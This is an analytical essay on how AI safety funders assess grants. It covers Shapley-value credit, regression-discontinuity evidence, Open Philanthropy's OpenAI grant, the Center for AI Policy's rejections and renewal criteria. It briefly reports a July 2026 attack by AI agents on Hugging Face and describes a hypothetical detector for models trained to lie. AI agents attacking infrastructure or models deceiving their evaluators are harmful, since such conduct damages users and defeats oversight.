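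The Shapley values of everyone who contributed to a result always add up to the result's total value. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argued for using them in philanthropy, two years before he evaluated the LTFF's grantees. His simplest example is Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, so neither gets any credit for calculus on that measure, while the Shapley value gives them half each.

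### When to use each measure

Counterfactual impact suits a funder deciding what to do when everyone else's plans are fixed. If funder A knows that B will pay for the researcher, A should spend its money elsewhere. But if A and B both reason this way and neither checks with the other, the researcher gets nothing and the world loses 12.

The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit after the event, for example when several funders report their results to the same donors, who don't want to count anything twice.

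Sempere argues that funders should also use Shapley values to choose projects. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project with an impact of 15, or each fund a separate $1,000 project with an impact of 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 if they fund the joint project, but only 10 if they fund separate ones. If they maximize counterfactual impact, they therefore choose the joint project and achieve a total of 15 instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximizing Shapley value leads them to choose the separate projects.

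This works if Alice and Bob decide together. But suppose Bob has already committed his $1,000 to the joint project and can't take it back. If Alice now moves to a separate project, her Shapley value rises from 7.5 to 10, while the total value falls from 15 to 10 because the joint project fails without her. A funder acting alone should therefore still consider what its own choice would change.

### Objections to Shapley values

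One problem is that the split of credit depends on who counts as a separate contributor. If funders A and B merged, the researcher and the merged funder would get 6 each, although A and B together got only 4 before. This could easily matter in AI safety, where Moskovitz's money now reaches grantees through both Coefficient Giving and SFF.

Sempere tested this with an invented example in which an Indian state spends $60 million on vaccinations and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders. When he treated the government as one body, the charity's cost per vaccination was 40 cents and the government's was about $18. When he split the government into ten agencies, the figures were $2.20 and about $17. The charity was still more cost-effective, but by a factor of about 8 instead of about 46. So the ranking may be more reliable than the numbers, at least when the gap is large.

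It is also unclear where the list of contributors should end. An interpretability paper depends on its author and its funder, but also on the company that released the model and the people who designed the chips. If 100 parties were all necessary, each would get a hundredth of the credit. An evaluator can reasonably limit the list to people who were trying to reduce risk, but this leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement.

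Others may object that the Shapley value gives two necessary contributors equal credit however different their contributions were. In a footnote to Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter, its chief executive wrote that a colleague who co-invented a malaria vaccine as a graduate student deserves much more credit than Coefficient does for later funding the vaccine's trials. The Shapley value would also give the colleague much more credit if other funders could have paid for the trials, as in the case where the researcher gets 8 and each funder gets 2. If nobody else would have paid, it would split the credit evenly.

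The most serious objection to Shapley values is probably that they require so many estimates. To calculate counterfactual impact, an evaluator has to estimate only one hypothetical outcome, what would have happened without the grant. A full Shapley calculation requires a value for every possible group of contributors, which means 8 groups for three contributors and more than a million for twenty. Approximations and Sempere's online calculator can help with the arithmetic, but the evaluator still has to supply the values.

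He also modelled a field with 500 projects, one large foundation that could fund 250 of them, and ten small foundations that could fund 20 each. The large foundation had more than half the money but received only about 8 percent of the credit. When he removed the small foundations and let the large one fund 450 projects, its share was 50 percent. When he restored the small foundations and made a few projects far more valuable than the rest, as hits-based funders expect, the large foundation's share fell below 1 percent.

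In the model, everyone knows which projects are best, so those projects always get funded. Hits-based funders usually think the opposite. But the model still shows how much a large funder's credit depends on what other funders would have done.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the work of the four-person lab that asked Coefficient for $600,000 is worth 12, and SFF would fund the lab if Coefficient refused. If Coefficient pays, SFF can spend the same money on its next-best project, which is worth 7. The impact of Coefficient's grant is then 7, the value of the project SFF can now fund. If Coefficient could have spent its $600,000 on something worth 9, it should have left the lab to SFF.

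In practice, Coefficient would not be sure what SFF would do. If it put the chance of SFF paying at 60 percent, the grant's expected impact would be 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 12 = 9, the same as the alternative's. A slightly different guess would tip the decision, and once Coefficient has paid, nobody can find out whether SFF would have. Open Philanthropy faced this problem with the eight marginal projects in FLI's competition.

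A grant can also attract money from other funders. In Sempere's example, a malaria charity spends $1 million on bednets and thereby attracts $400,000 from a second funder, which would otherwise have spent it on something half as useful. The charity's counterfactual impact is worth $1.2 million of bednets and the second funder's is worth $400,000. These add up to $1.6 million, but the two together produced only $1.4 million of value. Their Shapley values, $1.1 million and $300,000, add up to the correct total. An organisation that claims credit for all its follow-on funding, without subtracting what the money would have achieved elsewhere, claims even more than its counterfactual impact.

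A researcher who doesn't get a grant might do the same work anyway, at an AI company, in the evenings, or a year later. If the grant only brings a result forward by six months, its impact is the value of having the result six months sooner. That value could be large if the result arrives just before a company has to decide how to train a dangerous model, and almost nothing if nobody uses the result for five years.

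Results that come through other people are even harder to credit to one grant. A grant might pay for a student's first project, the project might help the student get a job, and in that job the student might persuade a company to adopt a safety test. If there is a 50 percent chance that the grant made the difference at each of these three steps, the chance that it made the difference to the test is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. An evaluator who put each step at 70 percent, which would seem reasonable, would get 34 percent, nearly three times as much.

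Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that Coefficient helped to start, is a recent example of a long chain from grant to result. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other group to analyse a July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

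Berger is probably right, but his claim is about all philanthropy together. In the example where either funder is enough, removing both funders loses 12, while removing one loses nothing. His remark also leaves open whether OpenAI would have found another capable group if Redwood had not existed.

### Comparing applicants near the funding line

A funder can get better evidence about what would have happened without a grant by comparing applicants who scored just above its funding cutoff with those who scored just below. If a fund supports everyone who scores above 2.5, applicants at 2.6 and 2.4 are likely to be very similar. If those just above the line do much better over the next few years, the grant is a likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all successful applicants with all rejected ones would be misleading, because the fund chose the applicants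 it judged stronger to begin with.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) used it in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of applications for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. NIH reviewers score the applications, and each institute within the NIH funds them roughly in order of score until its money runs out, so the cutoff varies by institute and year.

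The NIH sometimes funds applications out of order, so crossing the line makes a grant more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The study had to correct for this. Suppose crossing the line raises the chance of a grant from 20 to 80 percent, and applicants just above it publish 0.6 more papers on average than those just below. The extra papers come from the 60 percent of applicants whose funding depended on the line, so the average effect of a grant on them is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one paper.

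Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They attributed this to rejected applicants finding money elsewhere and continuing their research.

The study measured how much one grant changed one researcher's output in a field with many funders, so it does not show that a medical paper costs $1.7 million. Rejected researchers who won money from other funders presumably pushed out other applicants, whom the study did not follow. AI safety has fewer funders, so a rejection may matter more, although AI companies now also hire many of the same people.

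The method depends on applicants near the line being similar. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* provides some evidence that they are. It covers funded projects that reviewers had placed between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where lower is better. If the NIH had funded only the half with the best scores, a project in the more-cited half would have had a 58 percent chance of being funded, compared with 50 percent if the NIH had chosen at random.

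Without a comparison of this kind, a funder can easily confuse cause and effect. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* reports that a lab's best paper tends to be cited more in labs with more funding. But this was true of funding that arrived after the paper as well as before it. Later money can't have improved an earlier paper, so good labs were probably attracting the funding. An AI safety funder could run the same check on its grantees quite cheaply.

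### Whether AI safety funders could do this

None of the reviews by Open Philanthropy, Manifund or the LTFF's outside evaluators compares funded applicants with rejected ones. Funders may have made such comparisons privately.

The main difficulty is small sample sizes. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) compared successful and rejected applicants to a Russian grant competition in medicine. Only 24 of the 149 junior applicants won grants. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect for a research grant.

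The table gives the rough sample sizes an AI safety study would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The last row uses an effect like the one at the NIH and assumes a standard deviation of 14 papers. The outcomes in the other rows are invented.

| Outcome | Funded | Rejected | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in AI safety after three years | 60% | 40% | about 95 |
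| Works in AI safety after three years | 50% | 40% | about 385 |
| Produces a big success | 5% | 2% | about 590 |
| Papers in five years | 15 | 14 | about 3,100 |

A real study would need more people than this, because it would also have to estimate how outcomes rise with scores. The LTFF made 263 grants in the year to March 2023. If 28 percent of them were close to the line, as the fund estimated for 2022, that is about 74 a year. By pooling several years of applications, the fund could perhaps have detected a large effect on careers, but it had little chance of detecting an effect on big successes.

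MATS would be a much better place to start. Coefficient Giving reports that it admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, so a cohort of 100 implies about 1,400 to 2,500 applications, and hundreds of those applicants must have come close. Coefficient quotes a figure of over 80 percent for alumni working in the field but gives none for applicants who narrowly missed a place. MATS would deserve credit for about 20 percentage points if 60 percent of them also ended up in the field, and for about 60 if only 20 percent did. Finding out would take a short survey and some searching on LinkedIn.

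Even a good study that compares funded applicants with similar rejected ones would mostly describe applicants near the funding cutoff. A hits-based funder may have scored its few best grants well above that cutoff, where there are no similar rejected applicants for comparison.

### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

People still disagree about whether one of the largest early grants in AI safety had a good result, whereas in the examples so far, everyone agrees that the result was good and only the credit is in doubt.

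In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that mostly did research to advance AI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit OpenAI roughly once a week and to encourage research on alignment. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from this partnership, and thought OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years.

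Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Paul Christiano and her brother Dario. Both men worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had critics from the start. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the real benefit to OpenAI was public validation from a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

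OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. The nonprofit's own expenses then fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million, according to Fortune (2026). If Open Philanthropy paid its $10 million a year on schedule, it covered about a fifth of the nonprofit's 2018 expenses. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis and others had left to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

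In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Toner later testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and were routinely left uninformed, as reported in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). By then OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

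Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one at the end of the three years, but it does not appear to have published any of them. Coefficient Giving also left the grant off a 2026 list of its biggest wins, although in that list it credited its early funding with jump-starting the field of AI safety.

Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant to OpenAI, wrote on the EA Forum that OpenAI was virtually certain to have started without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created the for-profit arm sooner, or that its other early donors would have given more. He doubted that the grant had sped up AI and hoped it had slowed AI down. He also wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but that any one board member's influence is hard to establish.

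If Moskovitz is right that other money was available, the $30 million had little counterfactual impact, good or bad, and the case for the grant depends almost entirely on the board seat. Sempere complicates this defence with an example in which ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the damage is the same as if only one had. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, since the other nine would have released it anyway, but the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame. By the same reasoning, an early funder of OpenAI shares responsibility for whatever harm or good the company does, even if others would have provided the money.

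Karnofsky discussed the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but called the claim that OpenAI had been a negative force overall highly debatable. He also said the grant had been largely about taking part in OpenAI's early decisions.

The most direct argument about the grant's value is in the comments on *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (Remmelt, 2023). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, called it "quite likely the best grant that OpenPhil has made" in terms of counterfactual impact. He thought the board seat had made it noticeably easier to influence OpenAI and had increased OpenAI's emphasis on alignment. Nick Laing replied that neither Greenblatt nor Open Philanthropy, in its write-up, had considered that the grant might have accelerated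 a dangerous race.

Greenblatt said that making OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment would be well worth speeding up the AI race by 0.001 percent, though he expected the real speed-up to be far larger. Laing's instinct was that a 0.1 percent speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus on alignment would do good, but he was unsure enough that a decent counterargument could have changed his mind.

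On a ten-year path to dangerous AI, 0.001 percent is less than an hour and 0.1 percent is about four days. Greenblatt also guessed that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He did not think the grant was responsible for most of them being there, but if it was responsible for even 1 percent of that effect, it brought advanced AI forward by roughly 2 to 11 days. At the upper end of that range, Laing would probably count the grant as harmful, while Greenblatt might still think it was worth it.

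More evidence about the board seat would help. The 2023 dismissal showed that the board had real formal power but could not make its decision last. Karnofsky had left two years earlier, though, so the dismissal is weak evidence of what he achieved. In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Karnofsky could answer that by listing decisions it changed, but Moskovitz wrote that, for legal reasons, he was not sure what could be shared publicly.

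## The Center for AI Policy and the demand for written criteria

Funders rarely publish their reasons for rejecting an applicant, but some became public in 2025, when Jason Green-Lowe posted the rejection emails that AI safety funders had sent to the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). Green-Lowe ran CAIP, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for laws on advanced AI and was running out of money. He argued that none of the funders had a proper method for judging grants.

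CAIP did policy work, so some of its experience does not apply to research. Lobbying can backfire, US tax rules limit who can fund it, and much of it is confidential. For example, CAIP could not name the congressional offices that had accepted its edits to their bills, whereas anyone can read a published paper. But the same few funders judge both kinds of work, and at least one research group has also complained that it could not find out what the funders wanted.

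### CAIP's closure and earlier funding

Four volunteers launched CAIP in June 2023. It drafted a bill that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block a release if the audit was inadequate. By May 2025 it had ten staff and needed about $1.6 million a year. It counted 406 meetings with congressional staff and 46 appearances in mainstream media. It said three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed.

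The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had about $150,000 left that May. In June it stopped most operations and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for reviewing federal bills and supporting a grassroots network, and estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to have been CAIP's only large institutional supporter. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $288,000 for CAIP, while its previous round listed nothing under CAIP's name (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Green-Lowe also said that several donors, whom he did not name, had written six-figure cheques in 2024 after a half-hour video call, so he had benefited from the kind of informal decisions he criticised a year later.

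There is no public record of an earlier grant to CAIP from Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic or the LTFF, so their rejections look like refusals to start funding CAIP, not decisions to stop. SFF had not refused a renewal when CAIP closed, because it would not pay its 2025 grants until the autumn. Some of the unnamed donors may have stopped giving, since Green-Lowe said CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025.

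The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) enthusiasm for CAIP also had limits. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* uses its evaluators' numbers to show where extra money would have gone. CAIP would have received nothing from another $5 million and $90,000 from another $10 million.

### What the funders told CAIP

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest answer. It thought well of CAIP's policy ideas, but judged that the group's counterfactual impact did not meet an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups. Donations to such groups are not tax-deductible in the US, so money for them is scarce, and several other organisations were competing for it. Open Philanthropy also doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes". It thought the group's lobbying record was better than it had first believed, but still not strong enough.

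CAIP could have learned from the email that Open Philanthropy considered it good at developing policy and educating officials, which an ordinary charity can do, and weaker at lobbying, the activity for which it had chosen its tax status. But the email did not specify what lobbying record would have been good enough, or how CAIP compared with the groups that got the money.

The other funders said less.

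| Funder | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Longview | It had more promising AI policy opportunities than its donors could fund |
| LTFF | None; it sent a standard rejection in March 2024 and said it had too many applications to give feedback |
| SFF | Anonymous comments from evaluators, one of whom had mainly deferred to people in Washington |
| Macroscopic | None; it had discussed CAIP with its advisers and decided against a grant |

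Green-Lowe pressed the LTFF's managers for more detail. One manager, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, thought political advocacy was generally unpromising. He offered to write up his objections but never did. Another worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had been explicit about the risk of extinction, but the manager did not respond directly.

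The funders may have had reasons they did not want to put in an email. A reader of CAIP's last appeal warned that when every major funder has passed on an organisation, they often know something other donors don't and have little incentive to say it publicly. A former employee later wrote that CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs, and lost two founding members partly through disagreements about direction. None of these problems appears in the emails, though they are good reasons for a funder to hesitate.

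Other donors were more positive. One who had named CAIP among his top candidates in *Where I am donating in 2024* gave it $10,000 after reading the appeal.

### Green-Lowe's argument

Green-Lowe's case against the funders has four steps:

1. Their staff have almost no experience of making grants outside the effective altruism movement.
2. They can't make up for this by trial and error, because AI policy gives them so little feedback.
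3. They don't use a rubric (a written list of criteria with points for each), so personal taste and friendships can influence their decisions.
4. As a result, funders can't learn which of their methods work, and applicants can't learn how to do better.

He had just lost his organisation and his job, so he had an obvious interest in the conclusion. But he published the main emails in full and sent his draft to the five largest institutional funders a week before posting it. Several of the funders corrected factual errors. By his account, none of the corrections changed his main point, that these funders judged most AI policy grants informally.

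For the first step, he looked up the five funders' staff on LinkedIn and on the funders' websites. He found nobody working on AI safety grants who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. He also compared how many staff had research experience and how many had political experience. Counting borderline cases as fractions of a person, he got the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political advocates. The fractions are arbitrary, but the clear cases alone were more lopsided, with 15 researchers and one advocate.

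This supports his description of the staff, but it does not show that their background caused them to reject CAIP. Green-Lowe concluded that it did because he thought he had ruled out every good reason for preferring research to advocacy. Many funders would disagree that he had. Funders also consult outside political experts, though he thought many of them were too junior. Open Philanthropy hired its own political expert in April 2025, shortly after turning CAIP down.

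Green-Lowe first wrote about feedback that AI policy has an essentially binary outcome, in which civilisation either survives or does not. A reader objected that a funder could track a lobbying campaign's progress in much finer detail. Green-Lowe agreed that he had spoken too loosely, and suggested counting favourable press mentions, endorsements that congressional offices quote, and edits to bills. These proxies could show whether a group has influence in Congress, but not whether the resulting laws would prevent a catastrophe.

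Green-Lowe was mostly right about rubrics, though two funders had more structure than his account suggests. Open Philanthropy publishes six considerations for AI policy grants: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. It weighs them "holistically", and Green-Lowe could match the funder's email to at most three of them.

SFF asks each evaluator for a marginal utility function for every applicant, which is an estimate of how much good each further dollar would do. Software then calculates the grants from these estimates. Green-Lowe complained that SFF's evaluators had cited no numbers, but the evaluators' numerical estimates had determined how much CAIP received. Those estimates were still personal judgements, like the LTFF's scores, and an applicant could not have worked out in advance how to raise them.

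Longview says on its website that its grant recommendations include quantitative predictions of the main outcomes. Green-Lowe asked how it could have rejected CAIP without making such predictions. An investigator can reject a weaker candidate early and save the detailed forecasts for the finalists. But Longview had told Giving What We Can in 2023 that forecasts were optional, so even successful applicants may not always have had them.

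The fourth step is stronger for applicants than for funders. An applicant who receives Macroscopic's email learns only the decision. Open Philanthropy could learn something from its scored forecasts, but not whether it was wrong to reject CAIP.

### A rubric for homeless shelters

Green-Lowe's model comes from his previous job. For five years he worked at HomeBase, which ran yearly funding competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. Applicants knew the criteria in advance. A housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance, and up to 2 for helping them increase their income. The insurance points depended on the share of clients enrolled, so a programme that enrolled 60 percent might get 1.8 of the 3.

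For qualities that were harder to count, HomeBase described in detail what it wanted and gave points for each part. Independent judges scored the applications, and HomeBase averaged their scores, ranked the applicants and published the results. Federal law required this procedure, but Green-Lowe said people from private foundations and churches also considered it normal.

He wanted AI safety funders to be free to overrule a points total, as long as they wrote down why. He estimated that the work would cost Open Philanthropy roughly $600,000, or about half a percent of what it gave to AI policy each year.

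Suppose a funder scored two lobbying groups this way, giving the better group full points in each category and the other a proportional share.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with congressional staff | 400 | 40 |
| Edits accepted into bills | 3 | 6 |
| Score with 10 points for meetings, 10 for edits | 15 | 11 |
| Score with 5 points for meetings, 15 for edits | 12.5 | 15.5 |

Group A wins under one set of weights and Group B under the other. The rubric doesn't settle which weights are right, but it lets Group A see which ones the funder chose and argue with them. As a real example, Green-Lowe cited Ability Central, a foundation that supports people with disabilities. It gives five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project is needed. He thought this was a mistake, and could say so only because the foundation had written down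 its weights.

The comparison with homeless shelters has limits. Providing a bed to someone who would otherwise sleep outside achieves much of what a shelter's funder wants, while a meeting with a congressional aide is useful only if it eventually leads to a good law. A county also compares many similar programmes, but only a few groups lobby Congress about AI catastrophes, and their work differs quite a lot from one group to another. The weak feedback that Green-Lowe himself points out makes this worse, because a funder with little evidence of what works can't easily tell whether it is awarding points for the right things.

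Formal scores also don't guarantee good choices, as the weak link between NIH reviewers' scores and later citations suggests.

### Would grantees game the targets?

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that explicit targets would invite abuse. If a funder counted meetings, a group could arrange hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff in unimportant offices. Open Philanthropy's forecasting analyst had also worried about this problem, known as Goodhart's law.

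Green-Lowe replied that the funder could add a score for the quality of the meetings. He compared this to restaurant inspections, where owners know that inspectors will check for expired food and the cheapest way to pass is to throw it out. In his own work with shelters, he had counted the people sleeping in beds but also checked that the beds were clean and big enough. He thought few groups would bother to game a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant.

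This works well for things an inspector can check, but less well for lobbying, because someone has to decide whether a meeting was useful, which brings back much of the personal judgement the rubric was meant to control. Still, the risk of gaming is a reason to choose targets carefully and keep the right to overrule them, and it doesn't justify telling applicants nothing. A funder could have told CAIP that it cared about bill edits and senior contacts without promising money for any particular number.

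Green-Lowe said that if he had known in 2023 what his donors expected, he might have told them that the budget they were offering was too small to meet those expectations. He estimated that this could have saved about $2 million.

### Can funders estimate cost-effectiveness?

The LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP once suggested comparing projects by how many "micro-dooms" they avert, where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points averts 100 micro-dooms. If a year of CAIP's work did that for $1.6 million, each micro-doom averted would cost $16,000, which a funder could compare with the same figure for a research group.

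The manager later gave up on the idea. He told Green-Lowe that estimating correctly was so hard that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative best guesses, and he believed most grantmakers agreed. Green-Lowe answered that even a rough number is usually better than none. He argued that funders who couldn't guess the order of magnitude didn't know enough to choose between projects and should support every plausible one in the most effective category, which he took to be advocacy.

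That last step fails, because picking the most effective category requires the same kind of estimate. The manager's doubts about absolute figures seem reasonable, since nobody can check whether CAIP averted 100 micro-dooms or one. But a funder can think one group is ten times as promising as another without knowing how much risk either removes. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) uses rough multiples like this, distinguishing "10x opportunities" from "1x opportunities". If funders wrote down such a multiple, with a sentence on where it came from, a later reviewer would have something to check.

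### Should a fund have a single set of principles?

Another LTFF manager defended the lack of formal criteria by saying that the fund deliberately chose managers with different principles. His weaker reason was that he doubted any functional fund in the world had such criteria, but Green-Lowe's examples from mainstream foundations show that some do.

A single rubric with averaged scores could be a bad fit for hits-based giving. If one judge thinks a strange project is brilliant and four think it is worthless, it will get a low average. SFF designed its process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about.

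Green-Lowe proposed that each manager publish their own criteria, which would keep the variety among managers and still help applicants. When he asked about criteria, the manager said his own principles were scattered across years of forum comments and would be "kind of a pain to stitch together". Applicants would find them even harder to piece together, and wouldn't know which manager was going to read their application.

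### Apart Research's complaint

Apart Research, a research organisation that runs weekend research events and trains people for AI safety work, made a similar complaint in 2025. Unlike CAIP, it already had money from several of the main funders. It reported raising about $680,000 in the previous 12 months from SFF, Open Philanthropy and another AI safety fund (Apart Research, 2025). That money was due to run out in June, so it asked the public for $954,800 to cover another year.

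A donor asked on the EA Forum how Apart had got into this position. Apart replied under *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* that it had been "somewhat unlucky with the depth of grant reviews and feedback" from Open Philanthropy, and that it felt it had missed the chance to respond to the funder's doubts. Green-Lowe took this as a polite way of saying that Apart did not know why Open Philanthropy wasn't giving it more.

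Open Philanthropy had continued to fund Apart, however. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* records a $161,280 grant in January 2025, following earlier support in December 2022. Apart's complaint was about the size of the support and the quality of the review, and only Apart's side is public.

The LTFF's refusal was more surprising to Apart, which believed it had done better than expected with its previous LTFF grant. According to Apart, the manager who handled its application gave it their second-highest rating, and the fund turned it down only because it was short of money. If so, the refusal is very weak evidence about the quality of Apart's work, and a rubric would not have changed the outcome.

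Published criteria might have helped Apart in another way. Apart had been surprised by how much participants' personal stories mattered, and thought it had included too few in its applications. A funder that valued such stories could have said so in its criteria, and might also have had to consider whether they deserved that weight.

Apart was still operating and asking for donations in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Its campaign had raised $619,921 by July 2025, according to the wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised*. This was about 65 percent of the target and more than the $477,400 that Apart had said would last until the end of the year. Apart explained on Manifund that a co-founder who was also building a for-profit sister company had become interim chief executive while the board looked for a replacement.

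### Responses since 2025

No major AI safety funder appears to have published a scored rubric since Green-Lowe's posts. Coefficient Giving has addressed his complaint about staffing more than his complaint about method. It is hiring, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. A grantmaker responsible for that much money will have little time to write detailed letters to rejected applicants. Green-Lowe had said he wouldn't expect such letters if funders published their criteria and shared the scores.

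People outside the large funders are writing down some of the criteria. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, posted in July 2026, discusses questions like whether the applicant is the right person for the project and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Its author is preparing a course on the basics of AI safety grantmaking and has been recruiting grantmakers to help design it.

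## Do renewal decisions stop failing research

Written criteria like the ones Green-Lowe wanted could also help a funder decide when to stop paying for research that isn't working. AI safety funders mostly leave that decision until the grantee asks for a renewal.

### Four tests for a kill criterion

A kill criterion, or condition set in advance for ending a research project, is useful if it passes four tests:

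1. The funder and the researchers agree on it before the work starts.
2. It describes something observable, so that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it has happened.
3. It is binding. The work stops when the condition is met, unless someone overrules it and writes down why.
4. It concerns the research itself, and not the funder's budget, staffing or priorities.

Suppose Coefficient Giving gives the four-person lab its $600,000 to work on detecting deception. The lab could agree that after a year it will try its detector on ten models that another group has secretly trained to lie, and that it will drop the method if the detector catches fewer than six. This agreement would pass all four tests. A promise to make "good progress" would fail the second, and a promise to "take the results into account" would fail the third.

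The fourth test matters because funders often stop funding work for reasons unrelated to its value. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, withdrew from several areas and said the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work".

The table applies the tests to that decision and to conditions that funders have set for grantees.

| Case | Set in advance? | Observable? | Binding? | About the research? |
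|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015: further money depends on satisfactory progress reports | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| MIRI, 2016: Open Philanthropy's conditions for long-term renewal | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| LTFF, 2021: concrete output will count for more if Joe Collman reapplies | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Longview's unnamed technical grant: some money depends on the first year | Yes | Not public | Apparently | Apparently |
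| Resolution, 2026: $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs | Yes | Mostly | Apparently | No |
| Good Ventures, 2024: withdrawal from several areas | No | No | Yes | No |

Only Longview's condition might pass all four, but outsiders can't check because the details are private. Other funders may have similar private agreements, such as making the second half of a grant depend on milestones that aren't listed in a public database. The Center for AI Policy is not in the table because most of the funders that rejected it had never supported it.

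### The case for relying on renewals

Even without a kill criterion, a renewal decision may stop weak research. Habryka expected to review the LTFF's past grants better when new money was at stake, and the same should be true of other funders. Grants also end on known dates, so the question of whether to continue the research comes up even if everyone would prefer to avoid it.

Davis described a streamlined renewal process at Open Philanthropy in which the investigator skips one of the internal approvals, returns to the questions that the first investigation left open, and scores the original predictions. This takes much less work than a full retrospective and answers some of the same questions.

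Davis's clearest example of a funder refusing renewal because of results comes from outside AI safety. Open Philanthropy had funded Protect the People, which helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The programme aimed to place 150 farmers in 2016 and placed 58. Open Philanthropy had expected more interest from American farmers and less bureaucracy in getting visas. Largely for these reasons, it did not renew the grant.

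After the grant ended, two of the participating farms secured visas for 59 Haitian farmers. Davis acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might have stopped too early. The programme may also have already done the hard part by getting the first farms involved, and so no longer needed the money. The funder therefore could not be sure it had made the right decision, even with a numerical target and an exact count of the results.

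Most AI safety grants don't have a target like that. Davis wrote that field-building and policy grants rarely succeeded or failed clearly, and gave three examples of check-ins that had produced no major news. Open Philanthropy had renewed all three grants. This suggests that it usually renewed grants when a review was inconclusive.

### Why failing research can survive a renewal

General support funds an organisation without committing it to a research agenda, so a funder considering a renewal has to judge the organisation as a whole. A strong organisation may have one failing research project, and the funder can renew the grant for good reasons but unintentionally keep funding that project.

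The grantee can also change what it works on, as Timaeus did when it dropped parts of its plan while other work led to further research. A reviewer could reasonably find that encouraging, but if a team can always point to a newer idea, no single result will count against it. Where the funder hasn't published its conditions for renewal, outsiders can't tell whether it has changed them too. The conditions for renewing MIRI's grant were public, but one was so broad that almost any good news would have met it.

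Hits-based giving adds another difficulty, because the funder expected most of its grants to fail. Davis wrote that if a grant with a 50 percent chance of working fails, that shouldn't necessarily change how a funder thinks about giving. This is a sensible way to judge the original decision, but it doesn't settle whether to spend more on the same idea, because the first grant has usually changed the odds of success.

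In the earlier example, the lab's method had a one in ten chance of working and would be worth $20 million if it did. Suppose that a method that works would produce promising results in the first two years 80 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would do so 30 percent of the time. The lab gets no promising results. The chance that the method works is now:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.02 ÷ 0.65, or about 3 percent

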